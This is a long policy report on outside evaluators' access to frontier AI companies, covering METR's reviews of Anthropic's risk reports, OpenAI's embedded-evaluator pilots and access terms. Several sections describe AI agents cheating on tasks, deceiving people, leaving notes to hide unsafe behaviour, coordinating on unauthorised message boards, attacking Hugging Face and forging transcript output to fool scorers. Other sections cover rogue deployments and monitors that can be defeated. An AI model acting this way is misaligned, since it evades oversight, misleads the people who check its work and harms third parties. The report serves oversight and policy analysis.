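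Evaluators get access and reach conclusions before they publish, so a government that relies on published reports learns of their findings later. METR's four-company assessment ended on 16 March 2026, and its public report appeared 64 days later, on 19 May. Some of the evidence was more than 64 days old by then, since the assessment had begun 92 days before publication.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have involved similar or longer delays. METR (2026) published its review of the February 2026 report on 8 May, more than two months after the end of February. Anthropic's August report covered the period from 24 February to 15 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's review of the report's section on automated research assessed the models as of 15 July and appeared 113 days later, on 5 November.

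The company and the evaluator both contributed to that delay. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic published the report on 14 August, 30 days after the period it covered. METR's review came out 83 days later. METR spent part of that time checking a long, technical document against private evidence, and a faster review might have been worse.

AI models can change a good deal in 113 days. One common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete about half the time, counted in the hours or minutes that a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, the growth over 113 days is

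2^(113/122) ≈ 1.9.

If the best model could handle ten-hour tasks on 15 July, the trend would predict 19-hour tasks by 5 November. Over the 64 days before METR's May report, the same trend would predict that task length grew by a factor of about 1.4.

These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's original research found a doubling time of seven months, which would reduce the factor for 113 days to about 1.4. The measurements have also become less certain. METR warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it processed the test data. Most of METR's tasks involve software, although it found generally similar rates of improvement across nine benchmarks that included mathematics, robotics and self-driving.

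A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous or twice as useful for AI research. Progress is also uneven, because a company may finish no models for months and then two in quick succession. Particular abilities can improve much faster than the trend. For example, UK AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon for solving competition mathematics problems without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, released about ten weeks earlier. It cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score.

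Anthropic finished training Model 3 and Model 4 between mid-July and the end of October, so METR's review of the July models contained no information about either.

But METR's other work at Anthropic was much more current. Its 11-week study of research speed described the situation in October and came out in early November, so officials who read it got information that was at most a few weeks old. Long delays can be avoided in at least some cases, and METR's presence in the company probably helped.

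In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that help stop people from using its models for chemical or biological weapons. Faster publication would not have helped while nobody knew about the gap, but an outside team with access during those months might have found it.

Officials who run their own tests do not have to wait for the results to be published. UK AISI's main results on Astra appeared in OpenAI's document on 3 September, and UK AISI published its own account of the simulated attacks on 28 September. British ministers could have heard about the results before either date.

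An intermediary could warn officials just as quickly. METR wrote private reports for the four companies before preparing its public report, and it sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication. If an evaluator's contract allowed it, a government office could receive a private report at the same time as the company. If the danger were urgent, the evaluator could call officials the day it found the problem and send the evidence later.

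## What evaluators are allowed to examine inside a company

Suppose a developer claims that an unreleased model will not secretly work against the people using it. An evaluator who can only send the model questions might find a counterexample. To learn why the model behaves well, and whether the company would notice if it stopped, the evaluator also needs to see the training records and monitoring software and talk to people who can explain both.

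### Testing a model from outside

The shallowest access lets an evaluator give a model questions or tasks and read its answers. This works well for showing that a model can do something. If the model breaks into a test server, the evaluator knows it has that skill without seeing its training data. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks a skill, since it may have refused, misunderstood the task or lacked a tool that the company's own engineers give it.

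Rare behaviour is hard to rule out by running test scenarios. If an evaluator runs a scenario 300 times and never sees the behaviour, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is still about 1%, using the standard approximation of 3/n for n runs. At that rate, a company that gave the model 100,000 similar tasks a month would see about 1,000 cases a month. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that caps on the number of queries can prevent statistically significant results.

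An evaluator who can also read the chain of thought has a better chance of distinguishing a refusal, or a deliberately poor performance, from a real lack of ability. Evaluators also need the chain of thought to check a company's claim that its monitors would catch a model planning something harmful. They compare what the model did with what it wrote beforehand to see whether the writing revealed the plan. A model can leave important reasoning unwritten, though, so a chain of thought that shows no sign of wrongdoing is weaker evidence than one that does.

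Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters. Some evaluators can switch off the filters or use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. This lets them measure what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. Repeating the test with the safeguards on shows how much protection they add. For an internal model, the unprotected version may matter more, since the agents that breached Hugging Face seem to have run without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products.

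Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. By that definition, even METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards were black-box tests.

### Looking inside the model

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. As it processes a prompt, it computes other numbers, called activations. Grey-box access gives an evaluator a limited view of these internals, which might include some activations or the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a forbidden answer with a particular word, an evaluator may need thousands of attempts to measure that chance from text alone, but can read it directly from the probabilities.

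White-box access also lets evaluators see the model's full activations and its gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output), and train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can test a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If a little extra training sharply raises the model's score on a test of that ability, the model probably had the ability already and ordinary prompts had failed to bring it out. Evaluators have to keep the training short, or they may teach the model the skill they are testing for.

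Access to a model's activations may help evaluators detect when it behaves well because it recognises a test. Researchers can look for an internal pattern that accompanies this recognition, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. The interpretation is uncertain because the pattern may represent something else, but this method gives evaluators evidence that does not rely on the model's own account of its behaviour.

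Evaluators can do all of this without a copy of the weights. Under what researchers call structured access, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and runs an interface that carries out permitted analyses and returns the results.

### Training records and computing power

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and a scoring system rewards the attempts that do well. An evaluator who can see the saved attempts, called rollouts, and their rewards can check whether training encouraged the model to cheat or conceal its mistakes.

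OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A test of the finished model might never prompt it to write such a note. An evaluator with access to the training rollouts could find the first note, see what reward it earned and check whether the notes became more common afterwards.

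Training data can also help evaluators judge whether a good test result is meaningful. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, argues in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that outsiders need this data to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. Without it, they can't distinguish a model that has learned to accept shutdown from one that has only learned to pass the test.

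Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see how a company allocates its computing power. Records of which projects used its chips could reveal a large training run that the company had not disclosed. They could also help show whether AI caused a speed-up in research, which is a condition of Anthropic's threshold. An evaluator who can't see how much computing power the company added has to rely on its account of the cause. Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so an evaluator with inside access may be the only outsider who can check.

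Evaluators who are given more records also need more people to read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators would still have missed things even with access to every file OpenAI had.

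### Internal documents and interviews

Some safety claims are more about the company than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives as examples whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds when they flag something. If the monitors skip an internal server, an evaluator will not discover this by querying the model, but might learn it from a network diagram or an engineer.

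When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it had access to existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its review of the automated research section of the February 2026 report, it had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The missing passages let METR check whether Anthropic had cut anything that would change a reader's conclusion. A draft internal review may contain objections that staff later softened.

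Documents are useful to evaluators because people usually wrote them before they knew an outsider would read them, whereas interviewees can be tactful or misremember. But documents describe how a process should work, while an engineer can explain that, in practice, everyone ignores a particular alarm because it goes off forty times a day. Evaluators also learn from interviews which documents to request.

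### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU's Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, without specifying what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that companies, evaluators and officials could use to describe it:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information about the model. It might be enough for a minor update, or for a new model that poses little systemic risk.
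- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, which might suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a step change in capability, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

These levels combine access to the model with information about it, and the two do not always go together. In its pilot at OpenAI, as publicly described, Apollo gets a lot of information about training but seems mainly to query the models and their checkpoints. The information would fit AL2 or higher, but the model access looks closer to AL1, so officials who asked only for the level could get a misleading answer.

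Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions, and therefore how much those conclusions depend on trusting the company. At AAL-1, which they called the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-3 they would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

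Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the baseline for frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They do not consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet. For example, an evaluator can read a company's logs but has no established way to prove that the company doesn't keep a second set. METR's work inside Anthropic since October 2026 looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though nobody has formally graded it. A government that relied on that work would still be assuming that Anthropic had not set out to deceive METR.

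### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its access terms on 15 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, independence from the company, freedom to publish and enough access to study how it trained and safeguarded its models. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and only METR has reached the highest.

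OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with its own subject and terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the company's announcement.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (includes SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation, such as one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
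| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than in the lowest tier | Less access than an employee has |
| Anthropic, highest tier (six METR staff) | Internal systems, roughly as the company's own risk staff can; information that colleagues share | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, rollouts, rewards and monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
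| OpenAI and Transluce (six weeks) | Tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after training | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run in the first phase; narrower than METR proposed |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Few terms are public |

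METR's staff at Anthropic have company computers and office space. According to Reuters, Anthropic's partnerships with other evaluators are at an early stage and give them less access. One of those partners is Faculty, whose planned work includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It accepts that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Resident bank examiners work for a regulator whose authority comes from law, while METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation.

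At OpenAI, Apollo is to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld something for security or because it was unfavourable, since a record of a failed safeguard can be both embarrassing and useful to an attacker.

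METR is to choose its own priorities and design its own searches within the training run it studies. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitors again.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

When Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge in September, he promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms do not meet the pledge. He points out that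 OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told the broadcaster that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances about frontier models, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

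A complete set of rollouts from a company's largest reinforcement-learning run is very sensitive, and few outsiders have ever seen one, but it is still only a selection of what the company has. METR's staff at Anthropic can examine whatever their counterparts at the company can, except material in listed categories, while OpenAI's assessors can examine what the company has agreed to show them. If a problem lies in a system that neither side thought to include, the METR team might come across it at Anthropic, but Apollo, one of OpenAI's assessors, would probably have no reason to see it.

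Apollo Research has a reason to accept defined questions. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and a company that commits to a specific claim can be proved wrong. An assessor with a vague brief could spend four months reading files without reaching a conclusion. But a developer is unlikely to make a claim about a danger it has overlooked, so this method works best alongside some freedom to explore. Apollo has called for access equivalent to an employee's and describes the pilot as a first step.

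"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, because no employee sees everything. In October, METR suggested a more useful one, under which an evaluator should have access to code and infrastructure comparable to "what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that a footnote of OpenAI's describes METR's assessment as less expansive than METR had proposed. Transluce lacks an employee's access as well, so the November terms do not meet Altman's promise in any ordinary sense of the words. However, OpenAI calls them a first phase and could still widen them.

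### Who evaluators can talk to

OpenAI's restrictions on whom Apollo can talk to may matter as much as its restrictions on files. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI must approve them. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under these terms, an engineer who has noticed that a monitor is failing, and whose manager does not want to hear about it, can't take the matter privately to Apollo.

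According to Von Arx, none of OpenAI's assessors have access to its internal Slack chat, where staff discuss their work. Chat messages can show when people first noticed a problem and how seriously they took it, before anyone had prepared an explanation. Von Arx also thinks that only two of the four organisations can really talk to employees. OpenAI's announcement, which ITPro quotes, lists discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources available to assessors "based on what each evaluation needs", so some of the four may simply have fewer of them.

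OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can ask the company for a formal statement about things they learned informally. Apollo needs such a statement, or independent confirmation, before it can publish anything an employee told it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

Under Anthropic's simpler rule, employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers in general allow private interviews with staff. These would help even in a company with friendly managers, since people tend to describe a project's weaknesses more freely when the person who runs it is not in the room.

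### The October dismissals

Permission to talk is less useful if employees fear the consequences. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the company actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)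 reports both accounts. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. On 9 October it published a longer response (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*), saying that a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

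OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, so nobody outside the company can settle this. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even to a well-meaning nonprofit. But employees who read both accounts still don't know what they may safely tell an evaluator, and a cautious person would probably say less. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, although on narrower terms than METR had wanted. A written list of permitted topics, or a rule like Anthropic's, would give staff something to rely on in a dispute.

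### Security reasons for limiting access

Companies have reasons to restrict what outsiders see, and Charnock and colleagues describe risks that vary with the kind of access. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Access to safety filters or fine-tuning can reveal ways around a model's safeguards, which would help criminals if they leaked. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can expose trade secrets, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely and think companies can manage most of these risks.

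Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious.

Testing can cause accidental harm. The Hugging Face breach began in a cyber test that OpenAI was running, even though OpenAI knew the model better than an outsider would. An evaluator who tests an agent's hacking skills therefore has to isolate it as carefully as the developer should, which a small nonprofit may find difficult on its own equipment.

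Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another because they remember what worked. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding model architecture from METR, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Other METR staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, also cannot see the work of the six-person METR team. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the six with few colleagues who can check their reasoning.

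Companies in other industries reduce such risks by giving auditors temporary accounts, logging every file they open and showing them the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Working on site also helps, because evaluators can use the company's machines and the material never has to leave. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators in a company can provide deeper access under stronger security controls than outside testing does. Anthropic took a similar approach when it issued company hardware to METR's team.

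"Least privilege", a common security rule that gives each person only the information needed for a defined job, fits embedded evaluation badly. It suits someone checking a single claim, but an evaluator looking for problems the company has missed cannot list in advance the files that will contain them. Logging what evaluators open and acting on any misuse would let them explore more freely than requiring approval for each file.

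For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it so that no auditor reads the original. The summaries would need careful checking. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach found their AI agents unreliable, and unlike those investigators, an auditor with only a summary could not go back to the underlying records.

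## What evaluators have found about internal models

By early 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) were doing significant engineering work inside the leading AI companies. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission. It also asked how hard it would be for the company to shut such a group down.

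### Four companies and the risk of rogue agents

METR examined what harmful actions the AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were capable of (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt would get past the safeguards (opportunity). The companies decided which of the non-public facts they had given METR could appear in the public report.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes testing the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents did best where success is easy to check, such as rewriting a program or finding a security flaw, and they finished some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which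 an agent would need to stay hidden from a company looking for it.

To assess motive, METR collected real incidents and put little weight on staged tests of misbehaviour. The incidents came from the companies' published documents, their private reports, and METR's own tests, in which agents had cheated on tasks they seemed to have completed. The Decoder reported dozens of incidents across all the major companies. METR rated each one by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

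Agents' opportunity to misbehave depended largely on whether the company could follow their reasoning. The four companies gave METR architectural details showing that none of their best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. They also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. METR concluded that reading the chain of thought was likely to be an effective way to catch misbehaviour. The monitoring systems in use had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and a skilled person could defeat some of them.

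Overall, METR judged that internal agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

A government could have found some of the individual incidents in the companies' own publications, but not the architectural details, the incidents reported privately, or a single judgement that applied the same questions to four competitors. The architectural finding is probably the most valuable of these, since a government that wanted to require monitoring would need to know whether monitoring could work. But an official who read that monitors varied in quality would not have learned which company had the poor ones,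 because METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses. Any company could have left the pilot without public notice, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. Companies removed some colourful supporting details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

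The larger gap in the assessment was the period it covered. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, about two months after METR's assessment window closed, so a bigger team in February would not have found them either. METR was right to warn about the coming months, though. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised the attack on Hugging Face. This did not quite meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself for a test, but nobody had authorised what they did together.

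### Anthropic's February report on automated research

In its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR addressed a narrower question, whether the company had supported its conclusions. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In its May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not establish it.

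Many of the problems METR found were in a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was poorly framed, had too small a sample and offered answer choices that were too coarse. Its own earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

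Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. That version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

This review showed governments how much confidence Anthropic's statement deserved, though it contained no alarming news about the model. An official who read only the company's report might have taken the survey as solid evidence, and few officials would have had the private material needed to notice the miscounted answer. METR also pointed out that the argument didn't address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous.

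### The threshold in the August report

That kind of partial speed-up was the main issue in the next report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included the company's updated threshold for the automation of AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly caused by AI. Because the threshold is an early warning, a company could cross it with models that are not yet capable of causing a catastrophe. METR could therefore agree that the risk from the July models was low and still doubt that they were below the threshold.

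Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

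METR took figures from the private report and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". This seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, which is the precision needed to tell whether a speed-up of 1.97 is really below two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's broader complaint that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

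Most of the evidence about the cause comes from METR's companion study of research speed in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores, training data, and Anthropic's headcount records, staff surveys and spending on AI agents over time. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely were probably the company's best-informed people on the subject.

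Several findings support the case that Anthropic had reached the threshold by October. Benchmark scores had been rising at nearly twice the old rate for a year, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff using the best internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5.

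The productivity figure is hard to accept as stated, and METR calls the Anthropic self-reports behind it challenging to interpret. They come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, not risen twelvefold. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or AI may speed up parts of their work that weren't limiting their progress. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about early 2026 tools, the median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that.

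The benchmark evidence also has problems. METR's estimate of 1.9 could range from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices in the analysis, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in starting the speed-up in late 2025.

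The wording of the threshold matters too. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2, the increase was 1, and AI's share of it was 0.8. On this simple reckoning, AI alone would have brought the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old rate. A strict reader could therefore say that AI had not yet doubled the pace by itself. A more natural reading is that overall progress has to double and that AI has to be the main reason, in which case METR's best guesses put Anthropic at the line. These are estimates for October, and the evidence for the July models is weaker.

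In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He did not say whether the company had crossed its threshold, but promised a report within weeks that would address this.

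### What METR added to Anthropic's account

This is the closest an outside evaluator has come to detecting a jump in capability inside a company. Anthropic already had the data and had made its own estimates, and it chose to let METR look. McCandlish says the company started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

Some information about the speed-up was already public. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's study, had put it at 1.5 times or more, and that a card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had put it at about 1.7. A government that had read those documents carefully would not have been very surprised by a figure of 1.9.

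The government would have learned from METR that Anthropic's private account in August was less reassuring than its public one. That matters more than the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. An official who had decided to act only when Anthropic reached its own threshold would have read in the public account that it had not, and waited. She would have learned from the private account that Anthropic thought it might already have reached the threshold.

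The acceleration surprised experts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So a government that had asked well-informed outsiders for an estimate, without giving them access to internal data, would probably have got one that was too low.

It is less clear how much METR's team could have missed. Two and a half people worked for 11 weeks, a little over half a year of one person's time, to understand how a large company does its research. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information,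 and it was not confident in its latest view. METR might have published a different conclusion if Anthropic had ended the work a few weeks earlier.

Other reviews by the same organisation can be far less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. An official who heard that METR had "reviewed the report" would therefore need to ask which part.

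### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face was much shorter and covered a past event. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what OpenAI's agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt was under contract to it.

The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began a two-day visit that evening. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 and 15–16 August because they had raised questions about the data and said it was incomplete. They spoke in some depth to nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it. They also could not question the internal research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted.

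The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

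According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI's first account was that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

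If agents want to fool whoever is marking their work, and not just get the answers, restricting access to the answers isn't enough. The company has to worry about every system it uses to judge them, including its records. At least 96 of the transcripts the investigators examined, or about 7%, contained fake output that agents had inserted to test whether they could tamper with the record. The investigators found only small, obvious examples, but could not rule out subtler ones.

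A government would have learned all this from outside evaluators who had seen the raw records. It is unclear how much it would have learned from OpenAI without them, because the company's own published report drew partly on their work. The evaluators did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

The agreement did not cover some of the most useful questions. METR had suggested in July that such an investigation should examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues covered none of these, nor did they cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI added the question of whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, and the design had contributed,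 but asking it also shifted some attention from the model to the test.

OpenAI also chose the period covered, which ended on 13 July. In a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI itself disclosed the earlier message boards and said that agents had compromised more of its infrastructure after that date. On those points, a government would have learned more from the company than from the investigators.

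### The changes OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how its research model had been trained and used.

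That background could have mattered to officials, who would want to know how closely the model resembled products OpenAI was about to release. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

OpenAI also gave feedback on matters other than confidential information. In response, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote they explain that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. These considerations affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stand by its substantive claims.

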